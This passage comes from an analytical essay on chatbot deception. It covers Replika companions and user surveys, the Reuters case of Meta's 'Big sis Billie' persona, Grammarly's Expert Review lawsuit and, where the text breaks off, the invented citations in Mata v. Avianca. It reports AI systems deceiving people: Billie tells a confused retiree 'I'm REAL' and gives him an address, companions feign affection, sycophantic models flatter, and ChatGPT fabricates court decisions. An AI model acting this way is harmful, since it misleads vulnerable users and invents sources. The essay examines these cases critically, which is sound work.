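Other states may follow either course. Jordan Cohen, a healthcare lawyer not involved in the case, told TechTarget that he saw no reason why other regulators wouldn't bring similar claims if Pennsylvania won. But federal policy may limit the states. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and Cooley expects the survival of laws like Delaware's to depend partly on the outcome of those challenges.

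A ban on titles is easy to enforce because it doesn't depend on what anyone believed, but for the same reason it may cover harmless fiction. Read strictly, it could stop a chatbot from playing Dr Watson for a reader who had asked for a Sherlock Holmes story. A narrower law could allow fictional titles but prohibit chatbots from claiming a current licence from a real authority, or giving a number for one, when a user asks. Few stories would lose much, and a person looking for treatment would no longer get a false answer about whether the chatbot is licensed.

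## Companion chatbots whose users know they are talking to software

People who use Replika, an app for chatting with an artificial companion, know that software writes the replies, unlike the members of r/ChangeMyView, who didn't know that software was writing to them. Replika's users download it as an AI friend and give it a name and a face. Some still fall in love with it, and some believe that it has feelings. They can know that the companion is software without knowing whether it cares about them, and its messages suggest that it does.

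### What Replika imitates

The company Luka launched Replika in 2017, and by August 2024 it had more than 30 million users, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Users choose an avatar and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. The app remembers earlier conversations and offers voice calls. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024), a privacy review, mentions a paid upgrade to "Romantic Partner" status.

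In the account of mimicry taken from biology, a companion chatbot such as Replika imitates an affectionate person. When a friend says "I missed you", the words normally show that she thought about you while you were apart. Replika's messages resemble hers because its developer, Luka, wants replies that feel realistic.

Luka, the company behind Replika, tells users on its help pages that the chatbot has no thoughts, feelings or self-awareness, and that it may claim to be sentient anyway because of how the company trained it. "It's not lying", the company adds. Elsewhere the company acknowledges that a chat "feels like talking to a human being", although the product is "100% artificial intelligence". The help page on sentience calls the chatbot a tool, but the company's answer to a question about privacy calls it "Your AI friend" and promises that it "won't talk to anyone else".

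Replika's maker, Luka, is probably right that the chatbot isn't lying, but its affectionate replies could still be functional deception. Luka asks users to mark replies with a thumbs up or down, which trains Replika on what they enjoy, so a user who likes hearing "I missed you" will probably hear it more often. She may like it because she believes it or because she enjoys it as a line in a romance. The reply is functional deception only in the first case, where her false belief helps explain why Replika keeps saying it, and a thumbs up doesn't show which case applies.

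### What users believe about its feelings

Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They asked whether any existing robot or AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering.

| View of AI in general | Replika users | ChatGPT users |
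|---|---|---|
| Some AI is already sentient | 27.7% | 8.9% |
| AI will become sentient | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| AI will never be sentient | 16.8% | 32.7% |

When participants rated their own chatbots, Replika users rated theirs about one standard deviation higher on sentience than ChatGPT users did (*d* = 1.09). They also reported loving their chatbots more (*d* = 1.31) and rated them higher on being a person (*d* = 0.62). But the two groups hardly differed in how much they trusted their chatbots' advice and competence.

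The 27.7% is 28 people, and with sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 36%. Manoli and colleagues recruited some participants from online fan groups for each chatbot, whose members may be unusually devoted. Replika users were also more likely to think that artificial things in general have a soul or spirit. People who already think this may be drawn to Replika, so the survey can't show that the app gave them the idea.

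In interviews with 15 of the Replika users, about half thought that their companion's humanlike qualities were real, and the rest were torn. A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika, with a virtual child on the way, but said he was "not ready" to believe that she had thoughts and emotions. A 40-year-old woman backed up her Replika's chats every month because she felt she owed it that as a partner. When it once produced a scene of sexualised violence that gave her nightmares, she blamed programming that her companion didn't control. She knew about the software but still thought of her companion as somebody separate from it.

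Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" to describe how users become deeply attached to a companion without granting it the full status of a person. Many users said the conversations felt real while they were happening, but not when they thought about what they were talking to.

A user's attachment to a companion chatbot is poor evidence that she believes it cares about her. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), 37% of 101 users recruited on Reddit saw their Replika as a partner, but that figure doesn't measure how many thought the partner loved them back. A user may know that Replika is software and feel cared for when it asks about her day, without having a view on whether it cares. If she also believes that it cares, the question of deception becomes serious.

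### The companion as make-believe

Several philosophers think that users are mostly playing. A reader can cry over a character's death without believing that anybody has died, and a child putting a doll to bed need not believe that it is tired. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) describes conversations with artificial agents as an elaborate pretence in which the user gives the agent a life of its own. The pretence can continue while the app is closed, as when a user imagines what her companion has been doing all afternoon. The user's feelings are real, and an agent can calm or intensify them by responding, which a doll can't do.

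A shared pretence requires both parties to understand that they are pretending, and it is doubtful that a chatbot can understand this. The fiction view can avoid the problem by treating the chatbot as a prop, like a doll, so that only the user has to know that it is a game.

Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reaches a similar view from a puzzle about language. According to widely accepted theories of meaning, a chatbot's output should be meaningless, because the system has no intention to communicate and doesn't follow the conventions of a language. Yet people learn things from it. Mallory argues that we make believe the output means something, and can learn about the world by doing so. Similarly, someone told that Lecce is in the heel of Italy can work out where the town is by imagining the country as a boot, without believing that it is one.

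This makes the fiction view more plausible for chatbots that people consult for facts, but also less reassuring. If users can take true information from the fiction, they can also take false information from it. A user who regards her companion's affection as fiction may still believe what it tells her about her medication.

Users' freedom to edit the relationship supports the view that they treat it as fiction. One woman in the study by Manoli and colleagues asked her Replika whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it should tell her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. She took this as a breakup, was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness, then deleted the conversation from its memory. Only the deletion resembles an author revising a chapter. The begging looks much less like play, although people absorbed in a story can also forget for a while that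 it is fiction.

In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin discuss the make-believe account alongside the worry that people who respond to chatbots as if they were real persons may become dependent on them or open to exploitation. Users can know they are playing a game and still face both dangers, as gamblers do.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, object that the mistake often begins with playing along. Their example is a popular entomology teacher who has to teach the history of music. He plays the clarinet and talks confidently, and through their exchanges his pupils come to treat him as an expert, though he isn't one. Similarly, a user who lets a chatbot play a friend may come to credit it with abilities a friend would need. A 43-year-old man told Manoli and colleagues that he could be completely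 honest with his Replika and that AI companions were "also honest". That kind of honesty takes more than a friendly tone, and Replika's maker, Luka, warns that the chatbot may say things with no basis in fact.

### Banal deception

In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale used the term "banal deception" for everyday illusions that designers build into communication technology, such as a human name or a warm voice. These cues can work even when users don't believe that a person is inside the machine.

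In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues describe how banal deception is supposed to work. Designers arrange the setting to suit people's mental shortcuts, so users stay in a quick, trusting frame of mind and don't examine what they hear. The machine needs no motive or plan. Zhan and colleagues apply the idea to false information. Of the 220 people they surveyed about ChatGPT, 54% had encountered oversimplified answers and 42% outdated ones. The same mechanism could easily make people believe in a chatbot's feelings, but these results don't show that it does.

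The effect resembles a visual illusion in which two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. She isn't deceived about their length while she relies on the ruler, but she may misjudge it when she is tired and judges by eye. Similarly, a Replika user who says on reflection that the app has no feelings may keep paying for it because she feels it would be lonely without her.

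Umbrello and Natale, who studied voice assistants, argued that deception of this kind is a normal and often useful part of AI that communicates with people. Users readily give an assistant a gender or a personality, which can make it easier to talk to. But "deception" seems too strong a word for some of these reactions. A driver who thanks the satnav has reacted to a voice and probably hasn't formed a belief about it. The word fits better when the reaction turns into a judgment that the user acts on, like the decision to renew in December.

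The subject of the false belief also matters. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguished robots that mislead people about the outside world, robots that appear to have an inner state they lack, and robots that conceal a capacity they have. A companion that invents a train time misleads its user about the world. If it has no feelings, "I missed you" suggests an inner state it lacks. A companion that looked switched off while it kept recording would be concealing a capacity.

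Danaher thought the concealed capacity was the most serious of these, a form of betrayal. He worried less about apparent feelings because he held that we can judge other people's feelings only by their consistent behaviour. This argument is weaker for a language model if, as Schwitzgebel and Pober argue, imitation explains its affectionate words. Danaher's ranking still draws attention to concealed capacities, which the debate over love tends to obscure. Some users told Manoli and colleagues that they feared their chatbot could access medical or banking details they had never shared. If it could, that would be a clearer deception than any declaration of love.

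### How to tell play from false belief

Asking users whether their companion has feelings doesn't settle whether they are deceived, because they may answer as part of the pretence, and nobody can tell whether the answer is right. Krueger and Roberts's interest in the hours when the app is closed suggests asking instead what users think the companion does during that time. The model behind a companion app normally generates text only when a message or a timer prompts it. It doesn't spend the night thinking about a user, even if the app sends a message in the morning saying that it did.

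Researchers could have a companion chatbot send "I was thinking about you last night" to half of a group of users and "Good morning" to the other half. They could then ask both groups, outside the app and with a small payment for correct answers, what the companion had been doing overnight. If the first group felt fonder of the companion than the second but still answered "nothing", that would support the view that users treat what the companion says as fiction. If more people in the first group than in the second thought it had been thinking about them, an ordinary design cue would have misled people who knew it was software.

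The evidence is mixed. The man with the virtual family called that world make-believe, as we would expect on the fiction view. But the 28 Replika users who said that AI was already sentient were answering a questionnaire about AI in general, where they had no fiction to maintain, so they probably meant it. Their belief doesn't fit the idea of a hasty judgment especially well either, because some may have reached this minority view after months of thought. Manoli and colleagues found that companions feel real in the moment and unreal on reflection, which is compatible with both accounts because a good film can feel the same way.

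The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that millions of people will soon mistakenly attribute humanlike consciousness to AI friends, partners and assistants because of mimicry and role-play, and that nobody knows how to prevent it. Because the model keeps playing one character, the user seems to meet the same companion every evening, although separate computers may process successive replies. Birch thinks AI might be conscious in some very unfamiliar way, but that a friendly humanlike character would be no evidence of it.

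Birch's prediction about numbers could hold even if only a small share of users came to believe in Replika's feelings. One in ten of its 30 million users would be three million people. We can't judge from the survey whether one in ten is realistic, because it covered only heavy users, and many of the 30 million have presumably stopped using the app. But Birch's argument does identify a limit of disclosure, since an "AI" label corrects the belief that a chatbot is human without changing a user's belief that the AI loves her.

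### Big sis Billie

Not everyone who sees an AI label understands that they are talking to software. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, covers the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. He had never fully regained his concentration after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having spells of confusion, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening.

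On Facebook Messenger he exchanged messages with Big sis Billie, a chatbot persona that Meta had first developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner and presented as an older sister. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under her name, and her picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

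Wongbandue wrote that he had suffered a stroke and was confused. The chatbot, Billie, flirted with him, proposed a meeting and offered to leave the door unlocked. He asked several times whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him a New York address with a door code. His family tried to stop him from going. On the evening of 25 March he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

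In Danaher's terms, the address misled Wongbandue about the outside world, and "I'm REAL" claimed a body the chatbot didn't have. The fiction view explains little of this case. Horwitz, who describes the full transcript, found no point where Wongbandue expressed a wish for romantic role-play. Wongbandue asked a sincere question, got a false answer and packed a suitcase. His daughter Julie thought he would probably have been deterred if the chatbot hadn't said it was real.

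Most adults would have realised that Billie was a chatbot, if not from the label then from a door code that spelled out her name. Whether her imitation was recognisable therefore depends on whose abilities we use as the standard. California's Senate Bill 243, a 2025 law, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. This standard is based on a typical user and is a sensible way to decide how prominent a label should be. But applying it could mean treating Wongbandue as an exception, even though old age, strokes and confusion are common among Facebook users.

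A company might object that writing every character for its most confused user would spoil the fun for everyone else. This objection has some merit for an app like Replika, which people seek out because they want an artificial companion, but less for Messenger, where Meta placed its chatbot Billie among messages from family and friends. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that people have learned to treat that inbox as personal.

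Meta also didn't need to guess at Wongbandue's abilities in advance, because he had described his condition in the chat. The label can follow a general standard, while the chatbot's answers can depend on what each user has said. If a man says he is confused and then asks whether the woman inviting him to her flat is real, a truthful reply takes nothing away from other users. Even a healthy user who sincerely asks that question should get the same reply.

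Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which Reuters saw, ran to more than 200 pages and placed no restriction on a chatbot telling users it was a real person. Current and former employees said the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement, meaning how much people use its products. That suggests why Meta permitted flirtation, but it doesn't prove that people kept chatting because they believed Billie was a real woman. Without that proof, Billie's claim to be real can't be called functional deception on Meta's part. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas still proposed meetings and claimed to be real.

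### Reminders that the companion is software

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring disclosure. New York requires companion chatbots to state that they are not human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Maine also has a disclosure law. California requires reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. The reminders are meant to make users less attached to the chatbot and harder to mislead.

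Wongbandue's whole exchange with Billie came to about a thousand words, so a reminder timed to appear after three hours might never have appeared during it. A notice at the start of each new conversation would have given him more chances to realise that Billie was software, although he had already been shown one such notice and it had scrolled out of view.

People who already know that they are talking to a chatbot seem to gain little from being told again. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the eight-turn conversation. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot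 might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes measured: how far people trusted the chatbot, how sure they were that they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. For willingness to make amends, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.14 standard deviations, which rules out even a modest benefit. The two stronger warnings reduced trust slightly (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust) but didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's influence either.

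None of the banners changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, either. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, which a warning addressed to people's judgment doesn't change. This partly supports Natale's view that design cues can affect people who know the facts. The researchers asked people whether the chatbot made them feel cared for, not whether they thought it cared, so the result isn't evidence of a false belief.

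A plain label may have so little effect because people hardly need it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, and 150 of the 509 people who saw no AI label said afterwards that they had seen one. People may be so used to such notices that they assume one was there. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites other evaluations in which standard disclaimers often had limited effect in real use.

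Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, go further and argue that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026. They point out that people who form strong attachments to chatbots generally know they are talking to software. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. It could also upset some users who take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't a person, and it may make an isolated user feel lonelier. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared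 in the last message of a young person who died by suicide.

They also told WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, that what people confide to a chatbot lacks the protection it would have with a doctor or lawyer. A notice saying so would at least tell many users something they didn't know.

The warning deserves attention, but it rests on inference. Even if people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, it doesn't follow that a reminder makes them confide more. The claim that reminders are useless because users already know is also in some tension with the claim that they are harmful. If being reminded of a known fact can make somebody feel more alone, it might also make somebody else stop and think before following a companion's advice. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when reminders help and when to pause them. Their claim that reminders are ineffective concerns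 only people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, so it doesn't cover Wongbandue.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises a related concern, that reminders presenting a companion as mindless may deprive people of benefits they find meaningful. The size of those benefits is uncertain. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships with other humans, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Participants who wanted social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. The trial gives little evidence that companions harm the average user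 or cure loneliness. A 21-day trial also can't tell us much about long relationships, such as a two-year marriage to a Replika.

Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested repeated reminders on people who were attached to a companion, so both the laws in New York and California and the case against them rely on a guess about those users. A trial could randomly vary the frequency and content of reminders shown to lonely users. Replika's users already know that it is software, so the trial should include messages about beliefs that are in doubt, such as a statement that the companion doesn't think about its user between conversations. That statement might correct a false belief that the present reminders don't address. It might also be the most hurtful message, so researchers should test it carefully before any legislature requires it in regular reminders.

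## Grammarly's Expert Review: advice under real people's names

Emilie, the psychiatrist on Character.AI, was invented, but in August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly began attaching real people's names to editing advice that software had written. The novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin were among the "experts" in a paid feature called Expert Review. Grammarly hadn't asked Angwin, and it seems not to have asked the others either.

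A subscriber might wrongly think that Angwin had taken part in such advice, or might know that software wrote the comment and still wrongly think it was what Angwin would have said. Angwin also complained that her name had been used without permission, and that complaint didn't depend on anyone being misled.

### What subscribers saw

Romer-Friedman and Berman's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which Angwin's lawyers filed to open her lawsuit, describes what a subscriber saw after running Expert Review on a draft. Grammarly first displayed messages saying that it was reading the text and "finding experts to review your piece", then a line such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography. Her name then appeared beside particular passages, with brief comments such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion and a statement that Angwin had "inspired"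 it. Another button pasted sample text into the draft.

Angwin (2026) explains in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* that the comments appeared in little bubbles like those colleagues leave in Word or Google Docs. When the technology journalist Casey Newton tested the feature for *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, he saw the experts' names in blue next to the text, with nothing there to show that software had written the advice. A subscriber could read "Sharpen the opening" and rewrite her first paragraph without seeing the word "inspired", but she had to click past it to paste in the sample text.

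The company's marketing was inconsistent. A Grammarly product page, *Expert Review*, was headed "Feedback inspired by real experts". On a later store page, also titled *Expert Review*, Superhuman (the name Grammarly's parent company adopted in autumn 2025) wrote that the tool felt "like having trusted expert reviewers by your side", although it also mentioned publicly available expert content. Newton found the plainest disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page, where the company stated that references to experts were for information only and didn't indicate affiliation or endorsement.

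Software also chose the experts. Newton could click on topic tags to refine the suggestions, but he couldn't ask for a particular reviewer. Kaitlyn Tiffany of *The Atlantic*, whom reporters at The Verge had found among the experts, pasted in numerous articles of her own but never got herself as a reviewer, according to Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. The company told Hiltzik (2026), for his *Los Angeles Times* column *Why an AI firm known for fighting plagiarism has real authors*, that its data on experts came from other companies' language models and that it matched experts to the topic. The experts included William Strunk, co-author of *The Elements of Style*, who died in 1946, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. Some of the biographies gave outdated job titles, which the experts could have corrected if asked.

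### Exposure, withdrawal and the attribution defence

Expert Review attracted little notice until *Wired* reported on it in early March 2026. On 6 March a reporter at The Verge wrote that her boss was one of the experts, and Newton's article followed on 9 March. Superhuman first offered to let experts opt out by email. But it hadn't published a list of names, so, as Hiltzik points out, experts had no way of knowing they were included.

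On 11 March the company withdrew the feature and Angwin filed her suit. Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, said the announcement came before the filing and that Expert Review had had "very little usage", according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). He apologised, but called the legal claims meritless.

The company's main defence was that it had credited the experts. Alex Gay, a vice-president at Superhuman, said the experts appeared because their published works were publicly available and widely cited, as TechCrunch reported in *Grammarly's 'expert review' is just missing the actual experts*. Mehrotra later told The Verge's *Decoder* podcast that people deserve attribution when others use their work, as quoted in *Sloppelgängers*. Particle.news' *Superhuman CEO Defends Pulled 'Expert Review' as Attribution,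 Not Impersonation* summarises his argument that the tool presented its edits as "inspired by" the writers and linked to their work.

This defence is partly convincing for the longer explanations. Newton received one suggestion, under the name of the journalist John Carreyrou, to open with sensory imagery. The explanation cited *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou's book about the blood-testing company Theranos, and described the book's vivid detail. A reader can check that description against the book, although language models sometimes cite books that don't exist.

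But attribution credits people with something they have said or made, and Carreyrou didn't write the advice on the draft Newton pasted in, a colleague's account of a protest at OpenAI. Grammarly could have written "Open with a sensory detail, as Carreyrou does in *Bad Blood*", which would have credited him for the book without presenting him as the reviewer.

### Did subscribers think the experts took part?

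There is no published evidence of what subscribers believed. In the complaint, Angwin alleges that Superhuman built the tool so that customers would think the experts were giving feedback, or were at least associated with the tool. She alleges this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a client believes but doesn't know at first hand.

Subscribers could easily have believed that Stephen King had licensed his name or approved the advice, as celebrities do for other products. They could even have supposed that the late Carl Sagan's estate had agreed. Few probably thought that King was reading their cover letters himself within seconds, and even fewer that Sagan was, but the speed of the comments is no evidence against a licence or approval.

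Two readers who commented on Language Log's post disagreed about whether "inspired by" corrects this belief. One thought the phrase conventionally signals that the named person hasn't authorised the product. He compared it with films "inspired by a true story", which audiences expect to be looser with the facts than those "based on" one. The other replied that Grammarly had attached specific advice to specific people. The second reader has the better argument about Grammarly's comments themselves, because a film inspired by a real person doesn't show her name beside every line. The first reader's point applies to subscribers who clicked through and knew the convention.

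John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used scholars' names to make its feedback "feel more credible". That is a reasonable inference, since anyone could have given advice like "Sharpen the opening". Subscribers may have trusted the comments because they thought the experts had approved them, or because they thought the software was good at predicting what the experts would say. Either belief would support a charge of functional deception if it was false and helped to sell the feature. If a subscriber just enjoyed seeing Stephen King's name in the margin, that would not support the charge.

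### Was it the advice Angwin would have given?

A subscriber who has read the disclaimer knows that software wrote the comment and that Angwin never agreed to it. She may still take the comment as a fair estimate of Angwin's judgement. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "fidelity" for how accurately a model of a person matches that person's behaviour. A claim of fidelity can be false even when the label is clear and the person has given permission.

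Angwin said the edits under her name were "making the sentences worse, more complex", according to Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). If she is right, and would never have made such edits, the comments misrepresented her judgement as well as her involvement. Mehrotra came close to conceding this in his apology when he described as "valid" the feedback from experts who feared that the tool had "misrepresented their voices", a phrase reported in Futurism's *Grammarly Forgot to Mention Something in Its Giant Apology*. Better attribution wouldn't solve this problem, because attaching a person's name more prominently to advice they would reject makes the misrepresentation worse.

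In one edit, Grammarly went well beyond clumsy style and invented a patient for a draft news article about hospital websites that sent private health information to Facebook. Under Angwin's name, it suggested replacing the first sentence with a story about "Laura", a patient with a chronic condition who books an appointment online, and it offered a button to paste the story in. Angwin called this "deception", and it is hard to believe that an investigative reporter would advise anyone to make up a patient for a news story. If a subscriber had published the paragraph, readers would have been deceived about Laura without seeing Angwin's name or Grammarly's.

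Angwin is suing the company, so she is not a neutral judge of its imitation of her, and she based her judgement on screenshots and videos a friend had sent her. Newton, who has received real edits from the journalist Kara Swisher, gives her view a little support. He found the advice under Swisher's name nothing like her blunt and funny suggestions. A proper test would give Angwin and the software the same drafts, then ask colleagues she has edited to pick out her comments, much as Dennett's readers tried to pick out his answers. Superhuman doesn't appear to have published such a test.

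The suggestions were also likely to be poor because they drew, Mehrotra said, on the experts' published work, which mostly shows how people write, not how they edit. Editors' comments usually stay in private drafts, so very few subscribers can have seen a real edit by Angwin, and this made the imitation hard to catch.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that accurate imitations can be more dangerous to a person's reputation than poor ones, because people may attribute a convincing model's mistakes to the person but blame the software for an obvious caricature's. Expert Review could have done the same harm even if its imitations were inaccurate, since subscribers couldn't tell how accurate they were. Angwin gives the example of a student who follows the advice, gets a bad grade and blames her.

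### What the lawsuit covers

Angwin brought four claims on behalf of herself and everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. Two are for violating California's right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names and likenesses. One of these is under judge-made law and the other is under section 3344 of the state's Civil Code. The third claim is under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which require written consent before a company uses a living person's name for advertising or trade. The fourth is for unjust enrichment, in which she claims that the company unfairly kept money it made at the experts' expense.

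None of these claims requires that a subscriber was deceived. For the judge-made California claim, as the complaint sets it out, Angwin has to show that Superhuman used her identity to its advantage without her consent and injured her. A prominent disclaimer that she wasn't involved would have corrected a subscriber's mistake, but it wouldn't have supplied her consent. Copyright law wouldn't address this use of her identity. Schneider explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that copyright concerns the copying of creative work, while the right of publicity concerns the use of somebody's identity.

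The name and publicity laws pleaded in the case therefore directly cover only the use of the experts' names without consent. Subscribers' beliefs and the quality of the advice are relevant as evidence of harm. Angwin says she lost control over the work people associate with her name, and bad advice that subscribers think is hers makes that loss worse. But subscribers don't belong to the proposed class, so a subscriber who paid because she thought King had approved the advice would get nothing if the lawsuit succeeded. The New York statute doesn't protect Carl Sagan either, because section 50 covers only living people, though other laws may protect the names of the dead.

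Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Angwin has a strong case but left out several useful claims. In *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes* (2026), she suggests a federal claim for false endorsement, which would depend on whether consumers might think Angwin had taken part in the product or approved it. She also lists defamation and "false light", a claim for publicly misrepresenting someone. These seem closer to the problem of fidelity, particularly in Laura's case, because a reputation for inventing patients could end a reporter's career. Angwin would still have to prove readers thought the suggestion was hers.

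Angwin and Rothman disagree about whether new law is needed. Angwin wants a federal right of publicity because state laws vary, with some covering only celebrities and others only advertising, according to FlowingData's extract from her *New York Times* essay (2026). Rothman replies that virtually every state already offers some protection. She also warns that the NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress on digital replicas, could make things worse by letting other people control a person's voice or likeness without adequate safeguards for consent. The bill also has no provision against deceiving the public, and it might not have helped Angwin, because it covers voices and visual likenesses and Grammarly used only her name.

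Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York. As of early October 2026, he doesn't appear to have ruled on the claims. More than 100 other writers asked to join within days of the filing. Angwin's lawyer told Hiltzik that thousands might be affected, but that was speculation, since only Superhuman could produce the full list.

### When a user asks for the imitation

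Newton admits that anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to edit a draft the way he would. The chatbot's developer won't ask his permission or pay him, and the answer may lack even a small-print disclaimer. He considers Expert Review worse because Grammarly turned this general ability into a paid feature with a selection of real names, but he finds the difference smaller than he would like.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish four roles that help to explain the difference. The target is the person imitated, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and the interactor deals with its output. They had in mind models trained on one person's data. Expert Review seems to have relied on general language models, but the roles still fit. Angwin was a target, and the subscriber was the interactor. Superhuman created the feature, using other companies' models, and also operated it, since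 its system determined when Angwin's name appeared on a comment.

Someone who asks a chatbot to edit like Newton is both operator and interactor. He can't wrongly conclude that Newton volunteered, because he supplied the name himself. He can still overestimate how well the chatbot predicts Newton's advice, and Newton still hasn't agreed to anything. An Expert Review subscriber hadn't chosen Angwin and had to rely on Superhuman to explain why her name was there. Superhuman therefore had a duty to put that explanation beside her name, where the subscriber would read the advice.

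Neither Newton nor Angwin owns every technique that a reader could learn from them. Rothman wants the law to let people imitate a style as long as nobody is confused about its source or endorsement. A commenter on Language Log similarly argued that a company could sell edits that follow Strunk's rules without paying his heirs. Selling a reviewer called William Strunk is different because it also uses his name.

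Even a user who understands all this may reduce the target's income. Angwin told Hiltzik that Grammarly was trying to take her livelihood "and automate it". McIlroy-Young and colleagues foresaw this problem for people whose work is valuable because it is distinctively theirs, such as a popular tutor whose employer replaces him with a model of him. Angwin's worry is compatible with her description of the edits as terrible, because customers who have never worked with her may buy the cheaper version without realising it is worse. If the edits were excellent and everyone knew where they came from, the threat to her livelihood would be greater, and Grammarly would have a stronger reason to ask her first.

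### A philosopher who gave permission

Kaag, who criticised Grammarly for borrowing scholars' authority, spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for his own chatbot, made by the company Rebind. By his account in Times Higher Education, Rebind commissions such commentary under contract, and its software quotes the commentary word for word, with attribution, as a user reads the book.

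Because Kaag consented, the complaint about using his name doesn't apply. Users are right to believe that he took part, though they would be mistaken to think he is answering live. Misrepresenting his views is much less of a concern when the words are his, but it is still possible because the software selects which remark to quote. Something Kaag said about solitude could mislead a user who asked about loneliness.

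Rebind avoids most of the difficulty because its Kaag chatbot hardly imitates him and is closer to an indexed recording than to an impression. Permission solves less of the problem when software writes new sentences for someone. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe a person who lets a model of himself answer his email and makes it more polite than he is. Although he has agreed to this, and even if he labels the messages as the model's work, his correspondents could still get a false idea of his manners.

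Superhuman would face this problem with the version of Expert Review that Mehrotra has promised, in which experts have "real control" over how the company represents them. If Angwin had signed up, she would have no legal complaint, and a subscriber would be right to think that she had approved the product. The subscriber would also have more reason to trust each comment as Angwin's own opinion, although she couldn't read them all. Before selling such a service, the company would need to compare the comments with edits the expert had made and tell subscribers how often the two matched.

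## Invented citations: text that looks sourced

Grammarly borrowed authority from real people. A language model can also borrow it from documents, by citing a court decision or journal article that may not exist. A reference should be safer evidence than a doctor's tone or a companion's affection because anyone can look it up, but few readers do. In 2023, two New York lawyers became famous for relying on references to documents that did not exist.

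### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Castel (2023), the judge in the case, describes what followed in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was looking for court decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue the point, and it answered in general terms and cited no cases. He then told it to "provide case law" and later to "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions, six of which did not exist.

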